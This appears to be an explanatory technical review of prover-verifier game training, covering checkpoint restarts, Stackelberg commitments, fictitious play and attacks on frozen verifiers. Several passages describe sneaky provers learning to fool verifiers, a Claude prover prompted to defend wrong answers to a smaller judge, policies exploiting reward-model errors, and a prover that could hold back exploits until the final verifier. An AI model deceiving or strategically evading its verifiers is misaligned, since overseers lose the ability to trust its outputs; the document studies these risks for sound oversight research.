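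Later work studied a broader problem, *loss of plasticity*, in which a network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., 2024) showed that ordinary training can cause this over long sequences of tasks, and that continually reinitialising a small share of the network's least-used units can prevent it.

These findings support restarting the verifier more directly than restarting the prover. The verifier learns from a stored collection of solutions, as Nikishin and colleagues' agents learn from stored experience. Without restarts, it might stay fitted too closely to the crude exploits of the early rounds. The prover learns only from solutions it has just written, then discards them.

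Prover-verifier training has run for about four to eight rounds, while experiments on plasticity often use hundreds or thousands of tasks. Nikishin and colleagues also reset weights to random values, so their agents had to relearn a skill from stored data. A prover instead returns to a pretrained model that already writes fluently and solves some of the problems, so it has much less to relearn. However, any bias in the base checkpoint also returns with each restart.

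### What restarting costs

The helpful prover must relearn how to solve the problems in every round. In Kim and Lee's version of the original game, each new prover started from a base model that solved fewer than one in ten of the test problems. What earlier provers had learned about mathematics could affect the new one only indirectly, through the verifier.

Restarts may account for part of the legibility tax. In the Kirchner experiments, the last helpful prover trained for only one phase, which it shared with the sneaky role, so some of its lower accuracy may come from less training rather than from having to write clearly. Training a helpful prover for much longer against the final verifier would show how much of the accuracy gap closes, but the prover could learn to exploit any weaknesses left in that verifier, which would spoil the test.

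Kim and Lee's frozen solver avoids most of this drawback because it keeps its mathematical skill through every restart. Only the translator restarts, and it has to relearn how to rewrite solutions, not how to find answers.

How much extra computing power restarts need depends on what ends a phase. If every phase has a fixed length, a restarted prover takes exactly as many steps as a continued one, but it ends up with less training in total. If a phase lasts until the sneaky prover succeeds, each restart adds the steps needed to get back to where the last prover left off. Wolf and colleagues used fixed phases, and four rounds with a single seed took about 35 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor. At that scale, it is practical to repeat a few rounds to compare different starting points.

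For safety, the main drawback of restarting is that the new sneaky prover has no experience. Suppose a fresh sneaky prover needs 8,000 steps to fool the round 4 verifier, while the one from round 3 would need only another 500. The verifier looks very robust against fresh provers, but someone who had kept the old one could fool it in a sixteenth of the steps. This weakness would never show up during the rounds, because each one discards the experienced prover.

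Kirchner and colleagues report that after round 0, none of their separately trained attackers found an exploit within 8,000 steps in verifiers a hundredth of the prover's size. Those attackers presumably also started from the base checkpoint, so the result supports the claim that such a verifier is hard to fool from that starting point, but doesn't show that it's hard to fool in general.

In one of their tests of a frozen verifier, Anil and colleagues kept training the prover that had learned alongside it instead of restarting from the base checkpoint. That prover had already adapted to the verifier, but it might also have been stuck repeating the same strategies. Neither a continued prover nor a restarted one is always the stronger attacker, so a good evaluation would use both and report whichever succeeded first. This requires no change to training, since the researchers could restart the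 prover that supplies the next data mixture and keep a copy of the old one for testing.

In round 4 of Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game, the fresh sneaky prover failed to catch up. Continuing from the round 3 sneaky prover instead would have helped show whether the verifier had really become robust.

### Systems that keep their weights

Other training methods with a leader and a follower do continue from earlier checkpoints. *Multi-LLM Collaborative Alignment via Stackelberg Games* (Hahn, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trains a pool of language models that compete in pairs and judge one another's responses. The models are the followers, and the leader is an algorithm that chooses which instructions they compete on, giving more weight to those that have recently produced informative contests.

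Each of the eight iterations starts with the models from the end of the previous one. The leader keeps its weights on the instructions, and each model keeps a reputation score that determines how much its judgements count. The preference pairs from earlier iterations do not carry over. Prover-verifier training instead keeps old solutions but not model weights.

| System | Model weights at the start of a round | What else carries over |
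|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | base checkpoints for both players | solutions by earlier provers |
| Kim and Lee | base checkpoints for translator and verifier | earlier translations, and a frozen solver |
| Wolf and colleagues, most robust version | original checkpoints for policy and reward model | all earlier preference data |
| Hahn and colleagues | each model's latest checkpoint | instruction weights and reputations |

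Continuing from the current checkpoints suits Hahn and colleagues' goal, which is to keep improving the whole pool of models. They use a leader because an instruction that once separated the models may become too easy. If the models restarted from their base checkpoints each time, this change in difficulty would largely disappear and the leader would have little to track.

Their followers also don't attempt a full best response in each iteration. Each model takes one pass through the new training data at a low learning rate, so its behaviour changes only slightly. In the version that trains on preference pairs, the latest checkpoint is also the reference that keeps the model from moving too far, so the reference moves with the model. Hahn and colleagues compare their method with other ways of combining models, but these comparisons don't isolate the effect of continuing from the latest checkpoint.

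*DeepSeekMath-V2* also alternates between improving a verifier and using it to improve a proof generator, and it describes a cycle in which each improves the other. Such a cycle doesn't by itself require weights to carry over between rounds, since Kirchner and colleagues' work shows that provers' accuracy can rise even when they are restarted each round.

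## Does alternating training find the verifier's best commitment?

Alternating training does not always find the verifier's best commitment. It produces the rule that does best on solutions already written, which may not be the one that does best once the prover has responded. When the two rules differ, alternating training can move the verifier away from its best commitment even if training starts there.

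### A two-by-two example

Suppose a verifier can be lenient or strict, and a prover can write careless or careful solutions. Each cell gives the verifier's payoff and then the prover's.

| | Careless prover | Careful prover |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient verifier | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Strict verifier | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The verifier scores one point more by being lenient than by being strict, whatever the prover does, perhaps because a lenient verifier rejects fewer good solutions. The prover does better with careless solutions if the verifier is lenient and with careful ones if it is strict.

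When the verifier starts strict and the prover starts careful, the verifier's payoff is 2. If the players take turns choosing their best response to the other's latest choice, the verifier switches to leniency, which raises its payoff to 3. The prover then switches to careless solutions, and the verifier's payoff falls to 1. Neither player can now gain by changing alone, so the process stops. It ends in the same cell from any other starting point.

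A verifier that commits to strictness gets 2, because the prover responds with careful solutions and the verifier can't switch afterwards. It can do better still by randomising. Let $p$ be the probability that it is lenient. Careless solutions then earn the prover $p$ on average and careful ones earn $1-p$, so the prover stays careful as long as $p$ is at most one half. The verifier's payoff is

$$3p + 2(1-p) = 2 + p,$$

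which reaches 2.5 at an even mix. At exactly one half the prover is indifferent, so the 2.5 depends on it breaking the tie in the verifier's favour. A verifier that is lenient with probability 0.49 gets 2.49 without that assumption.

A frozen network that always gives the same solution the same score can't randomise by itself. Researchers could freeze two verifiers and pick one at random for each solution, but they would have to pick after the prover has written it. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a leader gains nothing from randomising if the follower can observe its actual move. In this game, a prover that knew which verifier it faced would write carelessly for the lenient one. The even mix would then earn 1.5, less than always using the strict verifier.

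### The term that alternation drops

The same game shows the problem with gradients. If $q$ is the probability that the prover is careful, the verifier's average payoff simplifies to $p + 2q$. More leniency raises the payoff directly through $p$, but it may also reduce $q$, which has twice the weight.

Suppose training leaves the prover's choice slightly noisy, with $q = \sigma(2 - 4p)$. At an even mix ($p = 1/2$), $q$ is also one half and falls as fast as $p$ rises. The verifier's total derivative is therefore $1 - 2 = -1$, so it should become stricter. An update that holds the prover fixed includes only the first term, 1, and makes the verifier more lenient. This update has the wrong sign, so smaller steps won't help.

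In general, let $\theta$ be the verifier's weights, $\phi$ the prover's weights and $\phi^*(\theta)$ the prover's best response. Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, give the leader's total derivative, which in this notation is

$$\frac{dL_V}{d\theta} \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{direct term}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{\partial L_V}{\partial \phi}\left(\frac{\partial^2 L_P}{\partial \phi^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 L_P}{\partial \phi\,\partial \theta}}_{\text{response term}}, \qquad \phi = \phi^*(\theta).$$

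The last factor in the response term measures how the gradient of the prover's loss with respect to the prover's weights shifts when the verifier changes. Multiplying by the inverse matrix converts that shift into a movement of the prover's weights, and the minus sign gives the movement's direction. The first factor measures how that movement changes the verifier's loss.

Alternating training uses only the direct term. The verifier trains on stored text, which doesn't change when its weights do, so the verifier's gradient doesn't account for what the next prover will write.

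### When is it safe to drop it?

If the two losses are opposed, so that $L_P = -L_V$, the response term is zero at an exact best response. The prover has already minimised its own loss, so a small change in its weights does not affect either loss to first order.

For a small example, let $\theta$ and $\phi$ be single numbers, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let

$$L_V = \theta\phi - \tfrac{1}{2}\phi^2, \qquad L_P = -L_V.$$

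The prover's best response is $\phi = \theta$, which leaves the verifier with a loss of $\theta^2/2$, so the verifier's best commitment is $\theta = 0$. At $\theta = 0.5$ the direct term is 0.5, which equals the slope of $\theta^2/2$ there. A small step takes the verifier to, say, 0.45, and its loss is lower after the prover responds again.

If the verifier is now trained to convergence against the frozen prover at $\phi = 0.5$, it moves to $\theta = -1$, where its loss against that prover is lowest. Once a new prover has responded, the verifier's loss is 0.5, four times what it was before the update. The next round moves the verifier to $1$, the one after that moves it back to $-1$, and every round ends with the highest possible loss. The gradient was correct at the starting point, but training moved the verifier far beyond the region where it was correct.

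Prover-verifier training fails to meet any of the three conditions:

- **A small step.** Researchers retrain the verifier from its base checkpoint in every round, so its behaviour can change a great deal between rounds.
- **An exact best response.** One training phase is too short to guarantee this, and most of the data mixture may consist of responses to even older verifiers.
- **Exactly opposed losses.** The verifier and the sneaky prover want opposite things, but the verifier and the helpful prover both want correct solutions to score highly.

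The helpful role would do no harm if each role had its own network with unlimited freedom. Each prover would already have maximised its score on every problem, so a small change in either one wouldn't affect the verifier's loss. With shared weights, the prover settles where a gain in one role is offset by an equal loss of reward in the other. A small shift towards the sneaky role then raises the verifier's loss by making correct solutions less convincing and wrong ones more convincing. The response term is therefore not zero, and training the verifier with that term included would favour scoring rules that push the shared weights towards the helpful role. Neither Kirchner and colleagues nor Kim and Lee report an estimate of the term's size.

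### A verifier that cycles

Whether keeping old exploits in the data mixture solves the problem depends on what the verifier is able to learn.

Suppose a small verifier can learn to check either the arithmetic in a solution or the set-up of its equations, but not both. A sneaky prover can put a flaw in either. The training mixture keeps every past exploit with equal weight, so the verifier learns whichever check catches more of them. If the two checks tie, it learns the one that catches the newest exploit.

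| Round | Arithmetic flaws in the mixture | Set-up flaws in the mixture | Verifier checks | Prover's new flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | arithmetic | set-up |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | set-up | arithmetic |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | arithmetic | set-up |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | set-up | arithmetic |

The prover fools the verifier in every round, and more rounds won't change this. A verifier that chose between the two checks at random, with even odds, would catch half of the wrong solutions whichever flaw the prover used. No other commitment does better, because the prover would always use the flaw that the verifier checks for less often.

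Over the four rounds, the verifiers check arithmetic half the time and set-up half the time. Their average is therefore the best commitment, but each verifier on its own is easy to fool, so deploying only the last one gives none of the benefit of averaging.

### Fictitious play

This resembles *fictitious play*, a procedure for solving games. Each player repeatedly chooses its best response to the average of the other's past moves. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that in two-player zero-sum games with finitely many moves, the players' average strategies approach an equilibrium.

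A verifier trained on an equal mixture of past solutions does roughly what fictitious play requires, but the prover doesn't, because it trains only against the current verifier.

The difference matters once there is a third flaw. Suppose a solution can also answer a different question from the one in the problem, but the base prover rarely makes this mistake. When the verifier checks arithmetic, the restarted prover quickly finds a set-up flaw, and when the verifier checks set-up, it finds an arithmetic flaw. Those two flaws are enough to get past the verifier in every round, so the third never enters the mixture and no verifier learns to check for it. The average verifier checks arithmetic half the time and set-up the other half, and it never checks whether the solution answers the right question.

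In fictitious play, the prover would respond to that average. It would get an arithmetic or set-up flaw past the verifier half the time but the third flaw every time, so it would switch to the third, and the mixture would then include examples of it. Robinson's theorem depends on the prover responding to the average, so it doesn't cover the alternating scheme.

Researchers could bring the scheme closer to fictitious play by saving every verifier and training the prover against all of them. Wolf and colleagues tested the equivalent for reward models, training the policy to maximise either the average or the lowest score across all the reward models so far. Pooling the preference data from all rounds helped far more than the other options. Taking the lowest score from the arithmetic and set-up verifiers would catch both flaws, but this approach requires running every saved model on every response,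 so the combined verifier would no longer be small.

### When does the cycling stop?

A larger verifier that can learn both checks stops cycling as soon as the mixture contains both flaws, which in the table happens in round 2.

The argument extends to any finite number of kinds of flaw. Suppose there are $K$ kinds, and the verifier rejects every kind in its mixture. A prover can then succeed only by using a kind that isn't in the mixture, and its solutions add that kind to the next mixture. Provers can therefore succeed at most $K$ times before the verifier rejects all of them. No one has to calculate a response term, because the verifier eventually trains on all the responses that a leader would have needed to anticipate.

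This needs strong assumptions. The verifier must be able to do all the checks at once, and must learn to recognise a kind of flaw in general from some examples of it. The mixture must never drop a flaw. The prover must find an exploit whenever one exists, or the rounds will end too early. And $K$ must be small enough for a handful of rounds, but there could be thousands of kinds of flaw if each is as narrow as one way of misreading one type of question.

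The argument also covers only soundness. If both provers write free-form solutions, the verifier described earlier, which can check only solutions in a fixed layout, scores everything at one half, and there may be no exploit for the rounds to remove. Alternation can improve on this if the base prover sometimes uses the layout. The verifier can then learn to score those solutions accurately, which rewards the helpful prover for writing more of them. If the base prover never uses the layout, the mixture contains no solutions from which the verifier could learn to check it.

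### What does a restarted verifier forget?

A restarted verifier loses any check that it can't relearn from the current mixture. Leaving an exploit in the mixture with a tiny weight may be little better than removing it, especially if the verifier has limited capacity. The weights on past rounds therefore determine how long the verifier keeps checking for old exploits.

Kirchner and colleagues gave each prover so far an equal share. Kim and Lee double the weight with each round.

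| Provers in the mixture besides the base prover | Round 1 prover, equal weights | Round 1 prover, doubling | Newest prover, equal weights | Newest prover, doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 13% | 25% | 53% |
| 7 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 12.5% | 50.2% |

The last row describes the mixture used to train the verifier that Kim and Lee's eighth translator faced. If each of the 128,000 solver solutions in the verifier's half received one sneaky translation, only about 1,000 of the translations would come from the round 1 translator.

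When each prover gets twice the weight of the one before, the newest always outweighs all the earlier ones combined, because $2^k$ is larger than $1 + 2 + \dots + 2^{k-1} = 2^k - 1$. A verifier that can learn only one check will therefore learn the one that catches the newest exploit, as if the researchers had discarded the older data. With equal weights, several old exploits of one kind can outweigh a single new exploit of another kind.

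Doubling puts most of the training on recent exploits, which may be the hardest to spot, and a verifier that catches subtle errors may not need many examples of crude ones. Kim and Lee don't compare doubling with equal weights.

Restarting the prover partly corrects for forgetting. If a verifier forgets an early exploit that is easy to reach from the base checkpoint, the next prover will probably rediscover it, and the exploit will re-enter the mixture with the largest weight, so the forgetting would last about one round. But no round follows the final verifier, so nothing corrects what it has forgotten. Researchers could check for forgetting by running each new verifier on the stored exploits from every earlier round, which takes little compute. If an old exploit's score rises again, the verifier has forgotten it.

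The mixture could also grow each round. This worked best for Wolf and colleagues, though the amount of training rises in proportion to the number of rounds. By round 4, their reward model also had four times as many examples as one trained on a fixed number, so less forgetting may account for only part of the gain.

### Following the total gradient

A more direct remedy is to include the response term in the verifier's updates. Fiez and colleagues study such an update for a leader whose follower plays an exact best response. They prove that in zero-sum games, every stable resting point of this process is a local Stackelberg equilibrium, and training that starts close enough to such a point converges to it. They also tested the update on generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitation data and the other is trained to distinguish that data from real data. The update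 removed the cycling that occurred when both networks followed their own gradients.

Their guarantees are local. In the lenient-or-strict game with the noisy prover, following the total gradient from an even mix takes the verifier to about 6% leniency and a payoff of 1.77, compared with 1.24 for full leniency. But if the verifier starts out more than about 94% lenient, even the total gradient leads to full leniency, because the prover is then so consistently careless that a slightly stricter verifier hardly changes the prover's behaviour.

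The formula also assumes that the prover has a single best response nearby that shifts smoothly with the verifier. In the layout example, the provers do equally well with any format, and if the verifier scored one even slightly higher, they would switch to it. The best response jumps, so the derivative doesn't exist in this case, where it would be most useful.

The response term is also hard to compute because it contains the inverse of a matrix with as many rows and columns as the prover has trainable weights. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) consider such inverses too computationally demanding for large models and replace them with an approximation that uses only first derivatives.

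### Learning at two speeds

In *two-timescale* methods, both players take gradient steps, but the follower learns faster. It stays close to its best response, so there is no need to solve for that response each time the leader changes. Fiez and colleagues prove that a version keeping the response term converges to Stackelberg equilibria in zero-sum games. For games with only partly opposed interests, such as the prover-verifier game, they prove only that it converges to stable points, which may not be equilibria.

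Pásztor and colleagues apply the idea to two language-model roles. The leader answers a prompt, the follower reads the answer and tries to write a better one, and a preference model compares the two. One network plays both roles with different prompts. They tried having the follower learn 1, 5 and 10 times as fast as the leader, and 5 worked best in their main comparison. The preference model favoured the follower's answer over the leader's in 60.5% of comparisons.

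Pásztor and colleagues' convergence guarantee applies to the *average* of the policies over the course of training, not to the last one. This could matter for a verifier. In the arithmetic and set-up example, the average verifier is the best commitment, while the latest one fails every time. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* that the final model is guaranteed to have the equilibrium's properties only if the last policy converges. The guarantee also requires an objective that is concave in the leader's policy and convex in the follower's. Pásztor and colleagues show that their objective meets this condition when the policies are tables of probabilities, but note that this may not carry over to a neural network's weights.

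Alternating rounds let the prover learn quickly, since it trains for thousands of steps against a fixed verifier. But the verifier then changes all at once, whereas the theory requires the leader, here the verifier, to change slowly.

*RL Tango* (2025) moves further from the frozen verifier by using reinforcement learning to train both a solution generator and a verifier in interleaved steps. The verifier writes a judgement of the solution's steps and is rewarded when its overall verdict is correct. Smaller alternating steps should reduce overshooting because they keep each model closer to the other's current behaviour. But they don't restore the response term, so they wouldn't fix the lenient-or-strict game, where even the smallest step goes in the wrong direction.

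### Evaluating a verifier by the response to it

In *Oracles & Followers*, Gerstgrasser and Parkes (2023) set out what a learning method must do for its optimum to be a Stackelberg equilibrium. The method must compute the follower's best response to every strategy the leader considers and judge the leader only by its payoff against that response. They call the procedure that computes the response an *oracle*.

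The prover's training phase is an approximate oracle, but researchers use its output to train the *next* verifier, not to judge the current one. They could meet both conditions, at least for a shortlist, by training several verifiers on different data mixtures, running a full prover phase against each, and keeping the one that was hardest to fool. Kirchner and colleagues did an informal version of this when they tuned the mixture. With four candidates, each round would need four prover phases instead of one.

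Gerstgrasser and Parkes reduce the computation the oracle needs by first training a single follower against many random leaders. The follower learns to respond to a new leader without retraining, after asking it a few fixed questions. In simple repeated games, learning took about 50,000 steps of play, while a method that retrained the follower every time needed at least 500,000. Those leaders had only five situations to respond to, so their answers to a few questions described them completely. No short list of test solutions could describe a language-model verifier as fully, though its scores on a few hundred might give a pretrained sneaky prover a useful head start.

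They also report two failures that bear on prover-verifier training. In one experiment, two diners, a leader and a follower, prefer different restaurants but would rather eat together than apart. Training reached the leader's preferred restaurant when the follower started afresh after each change by the leader, but could settle on the follower's favourite when the follower kept what it had learned. This gives some support to restarting the prover.

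Gerstgrasser and Parkes prove that the other failure can occur. A leader trained by standard reinforcement learning can fail to find its best strategy if the follower responds perfectly from the start. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, a leader may need to threaten to retaliate against betrayal. A follower that always cooperates never triggers the threat, so the leader gets no experience that would teach it to keep the threat. A verifier's rejection of the 126 solution is a threat of the same kind. Once provers stop writing such solutions, their new text no longer teaches the next verifier to reject them. The old exploits in the data mixture still teach this, which is another reason not to let their weight shrink towards zero.

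### What if the prover leads?

Some work on human feedback reverses the roles. Gauthier and colleagues describe STA-RLHF as a method in which the policy leads and the reward model follows. They adopt the same order and study a policy that anticipates how its outputs will change the next reward model.

In their analysis, such a policy should maximise the reward model's score $r$ plus a *steering* term. If the reward model learns by squared error from the true value $U$ of each response, the term for a response works out to

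$$(U - r)\,\big\langle \bar g,\; H^{-1}\nabla r\big\rangle,$$

where $\nabla r$ is the gradient of the response's score with respect to the reward model's weights, $\bar g$ is the average of that gradient over the policy's responses, and $H$ is the second-derivative matrix of the reward model's loss. As long as the inner product is positive, an overrated response loses some of its reward, because retraining on it would lower the policy's scores in general. Ordinary training omits this term. Gauthier and colleagues argue that the policy then exploits the reward model's errors and that retraining on the resulting data can reinforce them, which they call *alignment collapse*. They report that restoring an approximate version of the term prevented this in small simulations and with a language model of about a billion parameters. Their theory assumes that the reward model's loss has a single minimum.

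This is consistent with Anil and colleagues' result that the game goes wrong when the prover leads, because the verifier has different information in the two games. In their game, the verifier has only the prover's messages to go on, so a leading prover gains by making them uninformative. In the human-feedback game, the reward model learns from labels that reveal each response's true value, so the policy can't prevent the reward model from learning the value of the policy's responses.

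Foresight of this kind might be useful in the helpful prover, since it would discourage solutions that only look good, but it would defeat the purpose of the sneaky prover. Every exploit the sneaky prover reveals goes into the data mixture, so if it anticipated the next verifier's training, it would save its best exploits for the final verifier. A prover that trains only against the current verifier gains nothing by holding exploits back, so it uses whatever works.

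## What does a frozen verifier guarantee?

While the verifier's weights stay fixed, the same solution to the same problem always gets the same score. Freezing guarantees only this, and the score may still be wrong. But consistent scoring simplifies the prover's training and lets researchers test a verifier that isn't changing.

Freezing the verifier keeps the reward function fixed during the prover's phase, so the prover has an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, the kind that PPO and RLOO are built for. If the verifier kept learning during this phase, a solution that scored well at step 100 might score badly at step 200. The prover can still get stuck on a mediocre strategy with a frozen verifier, but not because the verifier is learning at the same time.

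Researchers can test several attackers against the same frozen verifier and compare the results. An exploit that works today will also work next month, so it is easy to confirm, but anyone who finds it can reuse it for as long as the verifier stays in service.

### What can a failed attack rule out?

Soundness is a claim about every incorrect solution, so a single exploit disproves it. Failed attempts can't prove it, however many there are, because they show only that the attackers researchers tried found no exploit within the budget they were given.

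Suppose an attacker succeeds with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $n$ attempts then fail with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value that makes this probability 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 failed attempts, the limit is just under 1%. Exploits can still exist below that limit. An attacker with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 22% chance of failing 300 times in a row, and can expect about 50 successes in 10,000 attempts.

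The limit also applies only to the attacker that was tested. Suppose a sneaky prover trains for 8,000 steps and then writes wrong solutions to 300 randomly chosen problems, all of which the verifier rejects. If the prover trains for another 12,000 steps, it becomes a different attacker, and the 300 earlier rejections put no limit on its new success rate.

A separate question is how often *training* an attacker produces a successful one. Each training run counts as one attempt, however many solutions the attacker writes, because those solutions all depend on what it learned in that run. At 95% confidence, the success rate could still be as high as 45% after five failed runs, or 95% after one. Getting this limit below 1% would take about 300 failed runs of thousands of steps each, so in practice the success rates of the most informative attacks are the least certain.

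A limit that covers every attacker has to come from how the check works. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* gives the example of Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. To check the claim that $AB = C$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ of zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. If $C$ is wrong, the comparison exposes the error with probability at least one half, so five independent tests all miss it with probability at most 1 in 32. This bound holds however clever the supplier of $C$ is, as long as they couldn't predict $r$, but nobody knows a comparable bound for a learned verifier.

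### Attacks on small networks

Anil and colleagues attacked their frozen verifiers in two ways: by training the prover further and by optimising its messages directly. The extra training lasted 500 gradient steps, enough to bring the prover close to convergence. The direct optimisation used L-BFGS, starting from the prover's own message, and ran for up to 300 steps but nearly always converged sooner.

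These attacks match the two orders of play in which their theorem holds. They ran both on two tasks. One was the binary erasure channel, this time with 16 possible messages, and the other was the search for a coloured plus sign in an image. For comparison, they also attacked verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover, which always argued for the true answer. Every verifier accepted all the true claims. They report these figures for precision:

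| Task | Attack | Verifier from the game | Verifier from cooperative training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure channel | retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Erasure channel | optimised messages | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign | retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Plus sign | optimised messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The word "precision" is probably a slip. Anil and colleagues define it as the share of "yes" verdicts that are correct, but a verifier that accepts every true claim gets some "yes" verdicts right, so its precision can't be zero. They also label the figures "specificity" in their captions, meaning the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and that makes sense. The cooperatively trained verifiers accepted every false claim. The game-trained verifier on the plus-sign task accepted about 1% of them when the attacker optimised its messages directly.

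The cooperative verifiers were never trained on misleading messages, so their training did not reward checking. Their accuracy with a cooperative prover would not have revealed this, which is a good reason to attack a verifier before trusting it.

On the erasure channel, Anil and colleagues kept training until the frozen game-trained verifier scored 1.0 on both measures, so the perfect scores were the condition for stopping. The result shows that training can produce such a verifier, but not how long the verifier would stay that good if training continued.

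On the plus-sign task, the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training. They reported the checkpoint that did best against optimised messages, and the best of four random seeds. (The verifier had become perfect against retrained provers well before that checkpoint, so direct optimisation was the harder test.)

Selecting a checkpoint this way can make the verifier look better than it is. Suppose every checkpoint accepts 2% of false claims and is tested on 200 of these claims. Each checkpoint has less than a 2% chance of rejecting all 200, but if the researchers test 40 checkpoints independently, there is about an even chance that at least one will. Picking the best checkpoint is a sensible way to get a good verifier, but a fair estimate of its quality requires a second attack that wasn't used to choose it. The contrast with cooperative training is too large for selection to explain,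 so I'd trust the direction of the result more than the 0.99 figure.

The erasure channel also allows a much stronger test. The verifier there sees only the message, so one could give it all 16 messages and see which ones it accepts. This would settle soundness for every possible prover restricted to those messages. Written solutions can't be tested exhaustively, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens.

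### Attacks on language-model verifiers

Kirchner and colleagues attacked verifiers of several sizes from five rounds of training. The attackers played only the sneaky role, and each trained with one of three rewards. Attacks with SRC, the reward from the main run, tested whether the verifiers seemed robust only because the sneaky prover had shared weights with a helpful one. Attacks with CGC tested whether robustness carried over to a different reward. The third reward was the verifier's score alone.

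An attack with SRC or CGC counted as successful if 95% of the attacker's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. The score-only attacker was not instructed to be wrong, so against a sound verifier it should have learned to solve the problems. Its attack counted as successful if the attacker's accuracy fell below 20%.

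Attackers needed more steps to exploit later verifiers, and larger verifiers were also harder to exploit. When verifiers had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute, no attack after round 0 succeeded within 8,000 steps. When they had a thousandth, the SRC and score-only attackers kept finding exploits until round 4, the last of the five rounds, so these smaller verifiers resisted attack only in that round, if at all.

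The test of the larger verifier ended at 8,000 steps without a successful attack, so that figure is only a minimum. An attack might have needed 9,000 steps or nine million to succeed. Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and say there is no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family. They use the attacks to rank verifiers, and read the rising step counts as a sign that fooling the verifier takes more compute in later rounds. The data support that claim much better than they support soundness.

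Because success depends on average scores, an attack can also fail while many of its wrong solutions receive high scores. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, and an attacker's wrong solutions score 3 on 30% of problems and 0 on the rest. The attack fails because its average is only 0.9, even though 30% of its wrong solutions score higher than the average correct one. The share of wrong solutions that score above a fixed threshold would be more useful to someone who wants to rely on single verdicts.

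Robustness to one attack didn't always carry over to another. In a separate series of runs, Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers on exploits from score-only provers. Some of these verifiers became so robust that score-only attackers no longer succeeded within 8,000 steps. But when SRC and CGC attackers were run against two sizes of verifier from this series, the verifiers from later rounds were only sometimes harder to exploit.

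All of these attackers learned from scores alone. An attacker with access to the verifier's weights could also use gradients to search for wording that raises the score, as Anil and colleagues did with their messages. Kirchner and colleagues say a more complete evaluation would include established attacks with and without access to the weights.

### A deceptive prover with no training

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports a 2026 test in which neither model was trained for the game. The prover, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the verifier, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, discussed the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. The prover was given the correct answer to each question and told to defend a wrong one. The verifier, which didn't know about the deception, could challenge the prover for up to 12 rounds.

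In the basic version, the verifier accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). In the second version, the prover was also told in its prompt that the verifier was a smaller model and to keep up a convincing defence, and the verifier accepted 18 (9.1%). The difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.307$). Four runs, three in the basic version, broke down because the prover's replies were badly formatted, and these count as rejections.

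According to the paper, the two rates cover only two particular strategies, not every prover that might adapt to the verifier, so they don't bound the rate of false acceptance. The 9.1% has a margin of error, from roughly 6% to 14%, but that range applies only to this prover with this prompt on similar questions. A prover trained against the verifier's verdicts would presumably succeed more often.

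The rate in ordinary use could be higher than even the 9.1%. When the same prover answered the questions honestly, its first answer was wrong on 47 of them, and the verifier accepted 7 of those wrong answers unchanged (14.9%). The numbers are small enough for chance to explain the difference. Another plausible explanation is that a capable model's honest mistakes cluster on hard questions, where a weaker verifier also struggles, while the deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions too.

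### The last move

If training stops after a prover's phase, any exploits the last prover found still work on the final verifier. The researchers can train one more verifier on those exploits, but then no prover has attacked the new one. Another prover phase would test it, but any exploits found in that phase would again work on the final verifier.

Kirchner and colleagues end each round by training the prover, so their final verifier has been tested, but any exploits the last prover found remain unpatched. Kim and Lee end each round by training the verifier, so no prover has attacked their final verifier. The previous verifier's test results don't apply to it, because a restarted verifier may lack a check that the previous one had.

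A natural stopping point is the first round in which the prover fails to fool the frozen verifier. That verifier has then survived one attack, but experiments with the board game Go suggest that this may be little evidence that it would survive others.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, worked with KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human but is known to fall for a trick that amateurs can learn to avoid. An opponent leads it to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo partly on games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker, and then trained the attacker against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. Both sides kept their weights between rounds, unlike the players in prover-verifier training.

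The final defender beat all the attackers it had trained against. But the ninth attacker, trained after that defender, won 42% of games against it even when the defender searched very deeply before each move. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new attacker that had never played the intermediate defenders. It won 81% of games with less than 5% of the defender's training compute, although it did worse when the defender searched more deeply. The new attacker still used a ring-shaped group, so after nine rounds the defender had learned to handle particular versions of the trick but not to avoid it in general.

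Three of the earlier defenders looked robust because their own attackers won relatively few games. The ninth attacker later beat all three, so Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck. The sneaky prover that failed in round 4 of Kim and Lee's reproduction of the original game could have got stuck too.

*Adversarial Policies* (2019) found the same pattern in a simulated contest where one humanoid tries to get past another. Retraining the victim cut the original attacker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. New attackers, trained against the retrained victims, won at least as often as the original had. They used a different trick, lying flat on the ground to trip the victim.

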